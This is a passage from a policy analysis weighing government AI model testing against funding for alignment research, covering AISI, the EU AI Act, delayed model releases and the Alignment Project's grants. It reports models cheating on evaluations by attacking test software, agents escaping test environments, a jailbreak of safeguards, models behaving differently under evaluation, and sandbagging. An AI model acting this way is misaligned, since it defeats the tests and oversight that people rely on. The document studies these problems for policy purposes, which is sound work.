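RUSI draws an important distinction between the EU's published legal basis and the secret threshold in the American executive order. A developer can read the Act and dispute how the Commission uses it, and citizens can see what their officials are allowed to do. The EU's approach is therefore a better model than the American scheme or Britain's private arrangements with companies for the claim that testing makes government action legitimate.

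But legal powers still leave gaps in access. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate access". The code does not define this, so a developer could offer much less than a thorough test requires. The Act also covers only models put on the EU market, so it probably excludes those available only to selected American organisations. Such models are likely to include the most dangerous ones.

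The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had a similar experience to AISI's. The Next Web reported that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks, but had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1. This suggests that being a European public body is not enough to get the latest model. It is weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a formal demand, because ENISA does not hold the Commission's powers under the AI Act.

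The Commission's spending on evaluation looks small beside its powers. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help the AI Office assess the risks of general-purpose models, including their use in cyberattacks and making biological weapons. That is about an eighth of what AISI receives in a year, although the Commission may eventually pay a different amount, and the figure excludes the cost of the AI Office's own staff.

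Extra spending on testing would probably give the European Commission more leverage than it would give the British government, because the Commission can act on what its testers find but has few of them. In Britain, the number of testers is no longer the main constraint.

The Commission may soon use its new powers on the two companies in the British dispute. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly asked them by mid-October how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

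These plans seem to have come from the companies' own disclosures. No public account mentions a Commission test as the reason. Evaluation could matter more once an investigation is open, because officials will have to judge whether the companies' technical answers are true, and if they cannot, they will be relying on the companies they are investigating.

### Whether a government test has changed a release

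The best documented delay is that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 25 June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to release the model at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

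OpenAI agreed and gave the authorities details of its first partners. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the White House cleared a general launch after technical testing and discussions with the company, and that OpenAI set it for 9 July. The restriction therefore delayed the general release by about two weeks, roughly what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to expect.

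Whether a test caused the delay is less clear. The White House had previewed the model's abilities before making its request, and a source told Axios that the White House intervened because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos. If the preview counts as a test, a test led to the restriction. The more formal testing came afterwards, and neither Holmberg nor Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions a flaw it uncovered or a change OpenAI made as a result.

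OpenAI also had good reason to agree regardless of the test results. Less than two weeks earlier, the American government had put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, three days after their release. Fable 5, intended for the general public, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with much stronger safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

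The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged them extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

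In this case a government test helped to confirm that a remedy worked, but private researchers had found the problem, and the leverage came from the threat of export controls. Anthropic also reported that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, the government took a model away from users worldwide for almost three weeks over a technique that offered attackers very little, and competent testers could have told ministers so before they acted. Preventing a needless emergency measure may be as valuable a use of testing as catching a dangerous model.

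A company's own tests can also delay a model. In August OpenAI slowed the development of Astra after internal evaluations in which it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The result mattered because OpenAI's safety rules, first published in 2023, required it to have the right safeguards in place before going further. No such rule applies to AISI's findings unless a developer chooses to adopt one.

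Ministers nevertheless say that AISI's tests change models. In a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, Narayan said AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. In another answer, the government described "tangible changes" to models before deployment. Neither answer identifies a model, a flaw or a fix. The claim is probably true, since a developer has good reason to repair a weakness that someone else found for free. But it is much weaker evidence that AISI could persuade a company to do something expensive, such as postponing a launch.

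## The argument that testing without remedies wastes money

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in six hours of attacking its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had to take the company's word for it. Shakeel Hashim, who described the episode in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), thought such tests were of limited use while companies had no obligation to listen to the testers.

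Some critics conclude from cases like this that governments need laws more than tests, and others that governments should put the money into remedies. A ministry has to distinguish between the two, because a law costs it very little, while a research programme on remedies could take up much of its AI safety budget.

### Alfour's case against evaluation

The best-known attack on testing comes from Gabriel Alfour, who, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture and advises ControlAI, an AI policy non-profit. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, published in February, Alfour (2026) argued that most policymakers have never heard that AI might cause human extinction, and that policy organisations worry too much about respectability to tell them. A follow-up essay the same year, *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, applied this complaint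 to AISI and two private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research. It makes four claims.

1. Tests lower risk only if something forces developers to act on the results. Apollo has published the assumptions behind its work, and the first two are that regulations demand outside audits and that they demand action after a worrying result.
2. Nothing forces developers to act. Alfour knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, postponed or constrained. Meanwhile testing uses up people and money that could have gone into campaigning for regulation.
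3. Testing puts the burden of proof on the public. Since experts disagree about whether advanced AI could kill everyone, developers should have to prove that their work is safe. Evaluators let them carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous.
4. Evaluators have reason not to demand tougher rules. Developers decide who gets access to a model, when, and under what confidentiality terms, and many senior evaluators used to work for them.

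Alfour writes of the evaluators that "until we actually ban “dangerous capabilities”, their work is not worth much". He advises donors to fund campaigns aimed at lawmakers and the public, and suggests ControlAI as one recipient. He discloses his interest in ControlAI, but it is still relevant when weighing his advice.

### The replies

Developers fix some flaws voluntarily, so the claim that tests achieve nothing without enforcement is too strong. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* credits AISI's findings with strengthening safeguards in real systems. It is unclear how much of the improvement is due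 to AISI, since the companies had their own reasons to stop jailbreaks. AISI could also still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. Alfour's claim is much more plausible for expensive measures, such as cancelling a launch, than for a new filter.

METR's staff instead argue that developers can bind themselves. Beth Barnes, who now runs METR, set out its original plan in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*. Evaluators would make tests so concrete that developers could agree in advance on what to do if a model reached a given threshold. Each company would then have less reason to fear that a competitor would gain by skipping the safeguard. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes the similar policies that companies later adopted, in which each company sets its own red lines and the security measures that each one triggers.

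OpenAI followed a rule of this kind when it slowed the development of Astra in August 2026. That is evidence for METR's plan, but OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the test and can change both. The plan also needs every serious competitor to sign up, because any that don't are free to go ahead.

Several commenters on Alfour's essay objected that laws do exist, listing the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's framework law. One pointed out that the EU's code of practice requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models. They are right that the essay overstates its case, though most of these laws fall far short of banning dangerous capabilities. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish their safety policies and report incidents. In April 2026, an Illinois bill proposed adding checks on whether companies follow those policies, as Transformer noted.

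Outside scrutiny also seems to have held up two models, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, in June 2026. But government power played a larger part in both cases than formal tests did, so Alfour could fairly cite them in support of his point.

Whether testing crowds out regulation is harder to settle. Commenters argued that testing instead helps regulation, because a legislature can pass a testing law more easily once testers and methods exist. Without them, it has to create an agency with broad powers and hope that the agency works out the details. The EU's code of practice, for example, leaves "appropriate access" undefined because lawmakers acted before the technical work was ready.

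Britain offers some evidence for Alfour, however. When an MP asked about compulsory tests, the minister pointed to AISI's voluntary work with developers, as a government would if it were using a testing institute to put off a law. But redirecting AISI's budget would not speed up a bill that lacks parliamentary time.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has given up hope that any scientific result will persuade lawmakers without an organised campaign behind it. One reply was that evaluations, besides their use in campaigning, help experts track what AI systems can do. Such tracking matters more to a government than to a campaign group. A security service, for example, needs to know whether a model can break into a power station's network, even if Parliament never debates the finding.

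Alfour is describing who should bear the burden of proof, but evaluators work under the law as it is. In Britain and the United States, a company may sell a new technology until a legislature restricts it, so somebody first has to make the case for restriction to legislators. One commenter compared this with American drug regulation. Congress did not require manufacturers to prove that a drug worked until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, and by then an agency already existed that could check the proof. AI testing might similarly prepare for a law that puts the burden of proof on companies. But a model isn't necessarily safe because evaluators found nothing, and AISI says that it does not aim to designate any system as safe.

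The worry about dependence on developers has the most direct support, some of it from evaluators. Barnes said in an interview that she would not describe METR's early work as meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements left METR without formal permission to alert anyone. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR still reported that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested in the same way. OpenAI evidently allowed METR to publish this embarrassing result, but readers cannot know whether it asked for changes.

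Dependence on developers can also give evaluators better access. In its account of the incident, AISI explained that it could switch off the developers' cyber filters in its July tests because it was a trusted partner. An outsider with an ordinary user account could not have measured the same abilities. AISI then published the unflattering results, which counts against the idea that evaluators keep quiet to protect their access.

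Alfour's evidence about staff is weaker. He notes that AISI's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and that its chief scientist at the time, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critics in the comments replied that few people have the expertise and that evaluators should be judged by what they do. Alfour answered that organisations hide much of what they do, so personal ties are useful evidence. Both points are reasonable, but having worked at OpenAI is poor evidence of loyalty to it. Irving, for example, who has since left AISI to co-found Resolution, argued in a June 2026 interview that governments should slow AI development immediately.

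Irving also said that one reason to have evaluators inside the state is that foreign governments often listen only to other governments. He said they took findings from METR and Apollo more seriously when AISI presented them alongside its own.

### Testing in place of alignment research

None of this is a reason for a finance ministry to pay for alignment research. Alfour wants a ban on dangerous systems, and would presumably be just as unhappy if AISI's £60 million went to university researchers instead of testers. The budget critique is based on the separate observation that a government can know exactly how dangerous a model is and still have no way to make it safe.

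An early version of this argument concerned private money. In late 2024, someone reviewed the grants database of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and counted $28 million in grants for technical AI safety that year. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of it, leaving about $9 million for all other work, a drop of about 80% since 2022. The author worried that the field would understand very well when dangerous systems emerge but have no means of preventing them.

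A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy replied that the year had two months left, that the database was missing some approved grants, and that much of the testing money came from a single call for proposals. The 80% fall is therefore probably an overestimate. The grantmaker agreed that evaluations do not create new ways of making AI safer, but expected alarming results to lead companies and governments to put more effort into safeguards. *What's the deal with evals* found funders "particularly enchanted" with evaluations and offered a similar explanation, that good measurements might convince policymakers that a warning sign is real.

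Philip Fox, who works at the Berlin think tank KIRA, made the clearest appeal for public money in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025). He argued that governments did not yet have public support for strict rules but could raise research spending cheaply and without much controversy. He estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment. That figure combines $176 million from philanthropists, companies and universities with $100 million for the government institutes, plus a generous margin for error.

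Fox proposed a Global Alignment Fund for the 11 countries that had set up AI safety institutes or promised to. Their combined GDP was about $60 trillion. If they spend around 2.8% of it on research and development, and governments pay a fifth of that, public research spending comes to about $340 billion. One percent of this is $3.4 billion, enough to raise global spending on alignment almost tenfold.

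Fox's baseline has problems. He counted all of the institutes' money as alignment spending, although most of it went on testing, so governments were spending even less on alignment than he counted. Private funding has since grown so much that $400 million is out of date as a ceiling. His definition of alignment also includes protection against jailbreaks, so his proposal is closer to a fund for remedies in general. But even if the true baseline were $1 billion, $3.4 billion would more than quadruple spending.

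Fox's argument does not depend on alignment being solvable. He wrote that policymakers would learn something important if a large, well-funded effort failed. That is true, although a ministry might reasonably want to spend less than $3.4 billion at first.

AISI itself made much of the case against a testing-only budget. In March 2025, it warned in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that the gap was "growing fast" and promised to do and fund more research on remedies. It also argued that control measures would not be enough, because many of them rely on people to check an AI system's suspicious actions, and people would be unable to tell what a sufficiently capable system was doing. More capable systems would therefore need alignment methods that work without such checks.

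While he was still at AISI, Irving called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in a UK government press release. In an October 2025 talk, summarised in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, he described it as a small field with few resources and only a handful of approaches.

Fox, Irving and AISI all want more money for remedies, but none of them proposes cutting government testing to pay for it. They make a persuasive case for spending additional money on remedies if researchers can use it well, which is a separate doubt about alignment grants. Their case would not justify closing a testing team. A ministry also needs measurements to choose between remedies. For example, it would waste money on alignment research if the danger came mainly from criminals modifying open-weight models.

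### What a test can show

Testing has limits however governments divide the money. One is that a test can show that a danger exists far more easily than it can show that none does. If an AI email assistant obeys a hidden instruction once, the tester has proved that it can happen. But if the tester sends 50 such emails and the assistant obeys none of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 emails without a failure, and even then the result would hold only for attacks like those tested.

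A test may also end before an AI agent has shown all it can do, because evaluators usually cap how much computing the agent may use on a task. AISI found that raising the cap changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the best models appear to improve. A criminal with more money than the tester could pay for more computing and get the same model to do more.

Cheating by models has recently become a serious problem for testing. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported that every model the institute had checked had tried to break the rules of its cyber tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the testing software. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models did not help much, since they described their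 own cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a result and believes that no cheating has inflated its published scores, but it expects these checks to get harder as models improve.

METR had already run into the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the attempts that involved cheating as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to the trade publication R&D World. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

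If a law had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, OpenAI could have cited 11.3 hours and a regulator 71, and the test would not have settled which was right. This is a weakness in plans that attach legal duties to test scores. A regulator could partly address it by fixing the scoring rule in advance, but developers would then train their models with that rule in mind.

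The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, warned that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). AISI has found that models can deliberately underperform when told to, although at the time it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. The Safety Report also found that tests often fail to predict performance in real use, because scores are inflated or the test environment is too artificial, as *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* explains.

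Flawed tests can also exaggerate danger, which can weaken the case for acting on good ones. AISI researchers criticised scheming tests, which check whether a model secretly works against its developers or users, for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. They compared the field to research in the 1970s that credited chimpanzees with sign language on thin evidence. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used the criticism to dismiss such evaluations as designed to grab headlines.

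Test results also go out of date quickly, so a minister who relies on one from two years ago can be badly misinformed. AISI reports that success rates on its tests of whether models can copy themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

Critics can use these results to argue that testing money buys imprecise information that soon goes out of date. But a government that stopped testing would have no such information at all, and fast-changing results are a reason to fund infrastructure that makes repeat tests cheap. The findings on cheating support the critics more clearly. AISI suggests that training models not to cheat would be a more fundamental solution, but warns that this may not be easy. Such training is alignment research, so some of the money for making tests more trustworthy belongs in the alignment budget.

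### When asking for evidence delays action

Testing could also do harm if governments put off acting until the next round of results. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argued that setting a high standard of evidence for regulation can make evidence harder to get. Developers know most about their own systems and have little reason to publish bad news, so proof of harm may stay inside the companies if lawmakers wait for it before requiring disclosure.

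The paper gives earlier examples of the same demand for evidence. In 1965 a doctor testified to the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Opponents of climate policy used similar words in 1990. More recently, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The demand can be sincere, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who makes it as a defender of industry.

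They also argue that researchers study what is easy to measure. Tests easily detect insults against an ethnic group, for instance, but subtler bias in a model's associations is harder to find and remains after training removes the insults. A good record can also mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth.

Their main target was a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who wanted policymakers to meet a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues criticised the article's proposals as vague and objected that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. But they partly agree with it. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing rules about what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but not rules about how developers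 work, such as duties to register models, report incidents or have outsiders assess the risks.

This seems right. A needless registration form wastes some staff time, while a needless ban can deprive users of a good product, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 may have done. Reporting duties also give a government evidence it would otherwise have to pay testers to find.

Public testing is compatible with this view, since government institutes are the first of the 15 policies that Casper and colleagues recommend. They checked seven jurisdictions against the list in February 2025. The EU had nine of the policies in full and five in part, while Britain had only one, its institute. Britain had paid for testers without requiring developers to tell them anything, which is awkward for ministers who present AISI as the foundation of an evidence-based policy.

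Another policy on the list would make developers commission independent risk assessments. If developers also had to pay for the assessments, a ministry could spend less on routine tests and more on remedies. However, an evaluator may be lenient with a developer that pays it. A speaker quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) suggested that companies could pay into a common pool or "pay but not select" their auditors. Either rule would reduce the conflict of interest. The state would still need some testers of its own to judge the quality of the private ones.

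### When the tester has legal powers

Alfour's objections are much weaker when the European Commission does the testing, because its powers under the AI Act mean it does not have to keep developers happy. The EU also requires developers to assess the risks of their most advanced models and plan how to reduce them, which moves part of the burden of proof to the companies. Alfour's description fits AISI much better, since AISI still relies on voluntary access.

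Legal powers could also improve the tests themselves. AISI could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, and it lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it studied cheating. A regulator could require both. But it could not ensure that a model behaves normally during a test, and 50 clean results would still not prove that the model is safe. The regulator would still have to hire from the same small group of experts, many of them from the companies it regulates.

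The budget critique is still almost entirely right. A regulator with the Commission's powers can always keep a dangerous model off the market, a crude remedy that requires no alignment research. But a ban works only until open-weight models catch up, so it delays the danger by a few months. A government that has spent its whole budget on testing will then have nobody working on a lasting fix.

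## The Alignment Project and other British funding for alignment research

Britain has funded alignment research through two main programmes. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, announced its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 and has awarded over £27 million to about 60 projects through it.

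### Who pays for the Alignment Project

AISI launched the fund with just over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the first backers, including public research bodies in Britain and Canada, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and Anthropic. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. By February 2026, the fund had grown by another £12 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, and Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several private funds also joined, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

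These two announcements give amounts only for OpenAI and AWS, so they establish only an upper limit on the public share. OpenAI gave 21% of the £27 million, so public bodies gave at most 79%, or at most 61% if the total includes all of the AWS credits. The true share must be lower because Anthropic, Microsoft and the private funds also contributed.

The Alignment Project is partly a shared application process for several funders. Four Canadian researchers won awards, and a Canadian research programme funded two projects from the Canadian institute Amii (Amii, 2026). Companies that apply may get venture capital in exchange for shares instead of a grant.

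Taking money from AI companies raises concerns about their influence. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant would not affect which projects were selected and would only let AISI fund more of the proposals it had already vetted. AISI's guidance does let certain funders apply their own scoring, but it does not name them. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the fund but told the trade publication Capacity (2026), in *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project*, that Britain should not depend too heavily on foreign technology giants for its AI infrastructure.

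### How AISI chooses the projects

Applicants can propose work on either control or alignment. AISI wrote in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it had deliberately picked research areas that the AI safety community underrates. It sorted its questions by academic discipline so that an economist or a cognitive scientist could find relevant ones without knowing the field of AI safety.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes the selection process. Applicants first sent a short outline. AISI researchers acting as "research sponsors" judged each outline on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity, and applicants had to pass on all five. Shortlisted teams then spent a few weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor. A separate panel reviewed the full proposals. It excluded the sponsors because they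 might have favoured proposals they had helped write. A selection board made the final decision.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries. It therefore funded at most 7.5% of applications and 59% of those it shortlisted. Each grant could be between £50,000 and £1 million. The average was about £450,000, or about £370,000 excluding computing credits if those made up £5 million of the total.

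At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects, so the later backers nearly doubled the round. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals would have cost about another £18 million. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on why the board turned them down. OpenAI's remark about vetted proposals suggests that a shortage of money, as well as poor quality, kept some projects from being funded.

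The terms suit some kinds of research better than others. AISI recommended that projects it funds directly last 4 to 6 months, compared with 6 to 24 months for the fund generally. These were not strict limits, but half a year is very short for basic research, and a university may need most of it to hire someone. The fund also pays monthly in arrears, which a large university can manage more easily than a small non-profit. Grantees own whatever they invent, and the fund gets a free licence to use it.

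AISI told applicants to expect decisions by 19 November 2025, but the government did not announce the awards until 20 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline for outlines. Some teams may have heard earlier.

### Why a testing institute runs the fund

One of Britain's research councils could have run the fund instead of AISI, which was originally set up to test models. OpenAI argued that AISI was well placed because it had already brought the backers together, had experts review the proposals and had run grant programmes before. AISI also had its own alignment researchers, which few research councils have, and they could tell applicants whether someone had already tried an idea.

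The minister, Narayan, told Parliament in December 2025 that AISI's role was to build an evidence base on risks such as loss of control, and that it had launched the fund for this reason. This is a weaker reason, because it explains why AISI would study the problem but not why it would pay for solutions.

One drawback of relying on in-house experts is that the fund depends on a few people staying. In February the government said that a second round would open in the summer, and in March the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still said so. By August AISI had changed the notice on the Alignment Project's website to say that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI did not give a reason there. One possible reason is that several members of the alignment team, which had run the first round, had left in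 June to found Resolution. The £120 million that the government promised AISI in October could easily pay for another round.

### What the grants have paid for

One of the first results is negative and concerns a method that AI companies already use. Developers train a model on a large body of text and then on examples of good behaviour, but the examples can't cover every situation the model will meet. Some developers therefore add a stage between the two, called alignment midtraining, in which they train the model on many documents about the principles it should follow. They hope it will then apply those principles in situations the examples don't cover.

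Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, with funding from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. They invented a world in which an AI model assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter sets out which crew should get each job, and that crew is often not the cheapest. The experiment had four steps.

1. The model read documents about the charter, 190 million tokens (word fragments) in all.
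2. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the crew that the charter favoured was also the cheapest. A model that cared only about cost would have made the same choices.
3. The researchers tested it on cases where the two crews differed. It followed the charter 90% of the time, so the midtraining had worked.
4. They repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time.

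Both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often when asked about it, so a tester who relied only on their answers would have missed the difference. In another experiment, the researchers left two of the charter's seven rules out of the training examples. Midtraining raised the largest model's compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53%, a real benefit, though compliance was still far from reliable.

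The task was artificial, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may use better methods than the published ones. Still, a developer that relies on midtraining now has good reason to look for conflicting examples in the rest of its training data.

In a second project, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT draw on mechanism design, the field of economics that studies how to write rules that give people reason to be honest even when they know more than the rule-maker. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary paper from September, applies it to an AI system whose abilities and preferences are both unknown. One of its examples is sandbagging, where a system pretends to be less capable than it is.

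Suppose a developer supervises strong systems closely and weak ones lightly. If a system values light supervision at 5 and close supervision at 2, a strong system gains 3 by failing its tests on purpose. To get an honest result, the developer has to offer strong systems something else worth at least 3, or supervise weak systems more closely too. A weak system can't pretend to be strong, because it can't pass a hard test.

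Bergemann and colleagues use this asymmetry between hiding an ability and faking one to work out which policies a developer can make effective through incentives alone. Their theory will be useful only if AI systems have preferences stable enough for rewards to influence them, a question that can't be settled mathematically.

The third project, by the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is about the training process. An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Many settings of those numbers can do equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere, and it is hard to predict which of them an ordinary optimiser will reach. With the Stanford team's method, Energy Conserving Descent, the settings reached follow a known probability distribution. The team will test whether this works at a meaningful scale, and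 whether a developer could use it to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

AISI also funded LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. LawZero is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio is on the Alignment Project's advisory board, whose job is to guide the research focus. According to its guidance, AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first review. It would still be good for AISI to explain publicly how it handled this application.

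### Safeguarded AI and the smaller schemes

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aims for mathematical guarantees, which would be stronger evidence than test results. For example, researchers would write a mathematical model of a power grid and a precise statement of what counts as safe. An AI system that proposed a plan for running the grid would also have to supply a proof that the plan was safe enough, and a computer would check the proof. Such a guarantee covers situations that no tester thought of, but only if the model is accurate. An accurate model is much easier to build for a power grid than for an assistant that talks to millions of people.

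Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out that the £59 million for Safeguarded AI was far larger than the new fund. The £59 million is still more than twice the Alignment Project's £27 million. ARIA, which funds Safeguarded AI, is a public agency, so Britain's largest public commitment to this kind of research is outside AISI's budget. Judging the country's split between testing and remedies by AISI alone therefore underestimates spending on remedies. ARIA also backs the Alignment Project, so adding the two totals would count some money twice.

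AISI's two older grant schemes are much smaller. Its *Grants* page lists 20 projects under the Systemic AI Safety Grants. Even at the maximum of £200,000 each, they would cost £4 million, less than half of the £8.5 million the government announced for the scheme. The Challenge Fund offers between £50,000 and £200,000 per project.

### Doubts about public alignment grants

**Weak projects are hard to tell from strong ones.** A cancer drug can be tested in a clinical trial, but alignment research can't be tested on the systems that matter most, because nobody has built them yet. A correct proof may have nothing to do with how real models behave. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the example of judging how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI agent is scheming. They expect experts to disagree about some questions like this, but say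 the extent of the problem is an open question. Their paper is about supervising AIs that do research, but a grant panel has to make the same kind of judgement.

Private funders have this problem too, so it is not a reason to prefer them. Reviewers don't need to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose 80 of the 800 applications were strong, and the reviewers accepted 40% of the strong ones and 4% of the weak ones. They would have funded 32 strong projects and 29 weak ones, whereas a lottery for 60 grants would have picked about six strong ones. The fund would then have spent about £840,000 per strong project, compared with £4.5 million under the lottery. The real numbers are unknown, and if reviewers can't recognise good theoretical work at all, the lottery is the better comparison for the theoretical part of the fund.

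If alignment funding grows faster than expertise, it may reward the wrong work. Newcomers would mostly learn from other newcomers and soon review each other's grants, and researchers would relabel their existing work as alignment. The field could then settle on standards of success that have little to do with safety, and good work would become harder to find.

This objection is serious for a sudden increase to billions, such as Fox's proposed $3.4 billion fund, but weak for £27 million, especially when AISI turned down more than nine in ten applicants. The 466 institutions that applied must include many with no history in alignment. Some of their researchers probably brought new ideas, while others relabelled old ones. AISI could find out which by assessing the first 60 projects, and publish the results before it funds many more.

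**Companies may already pay for the useful part.** They have the newest models, the computing power and a commercial reason to make their products reliable. When OpenAI announced its grant, it responded that companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models but have no advantage in many other kinds, and that outside work matters most if today's main methods stop working. Resolution argues more harshly that safety research at the companies has collapsed into too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. OpenAI was explaining its own donation and Resolution was recruiting, so neither is neutral. The midtraining study is better evidence for outside research. Companies had promoted the method, but there was little public evidence on whether it worked, and a company has less reason than an outsider to publish a result like 13%.

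Companies may also ignore what outsiders discover. Much of AISI's research agenda concerns scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise systems that are better than they are at the task. As of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), though companies may be using some without saying so. A funder that wants its research to make products safer should probably ask applicants which developer would adopt the method, and why.

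**Some results also make AI more capable.** AISI's description of the Stanford project, for example, includes a test of whether a change to the model's architecture speeds up training and improves performance. Silverstein had already co-written a paper on the approach, *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026). If the method works, every developer can use it to train models faster, including developers with no interest in alignment.

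The usual reply, that a grant of under £1 million makes little difference beside what companies spend on capabilities, is true of most projects, but a better optimiser could matter far more than its cost suggests. A funder can reduce the risk by reviewing sensitive results before publication, as Resolution plans to do with its own work. AISI decides on publication restrictions case by case. The government may not see a problem, since it described alignment as a way to remove a barrier to AI adoption when it announced the fund. The quality of the research will not settle this objection between a minister who wants faster adoption and a critic who fears it.

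### Resolution and the arrival of large private grants

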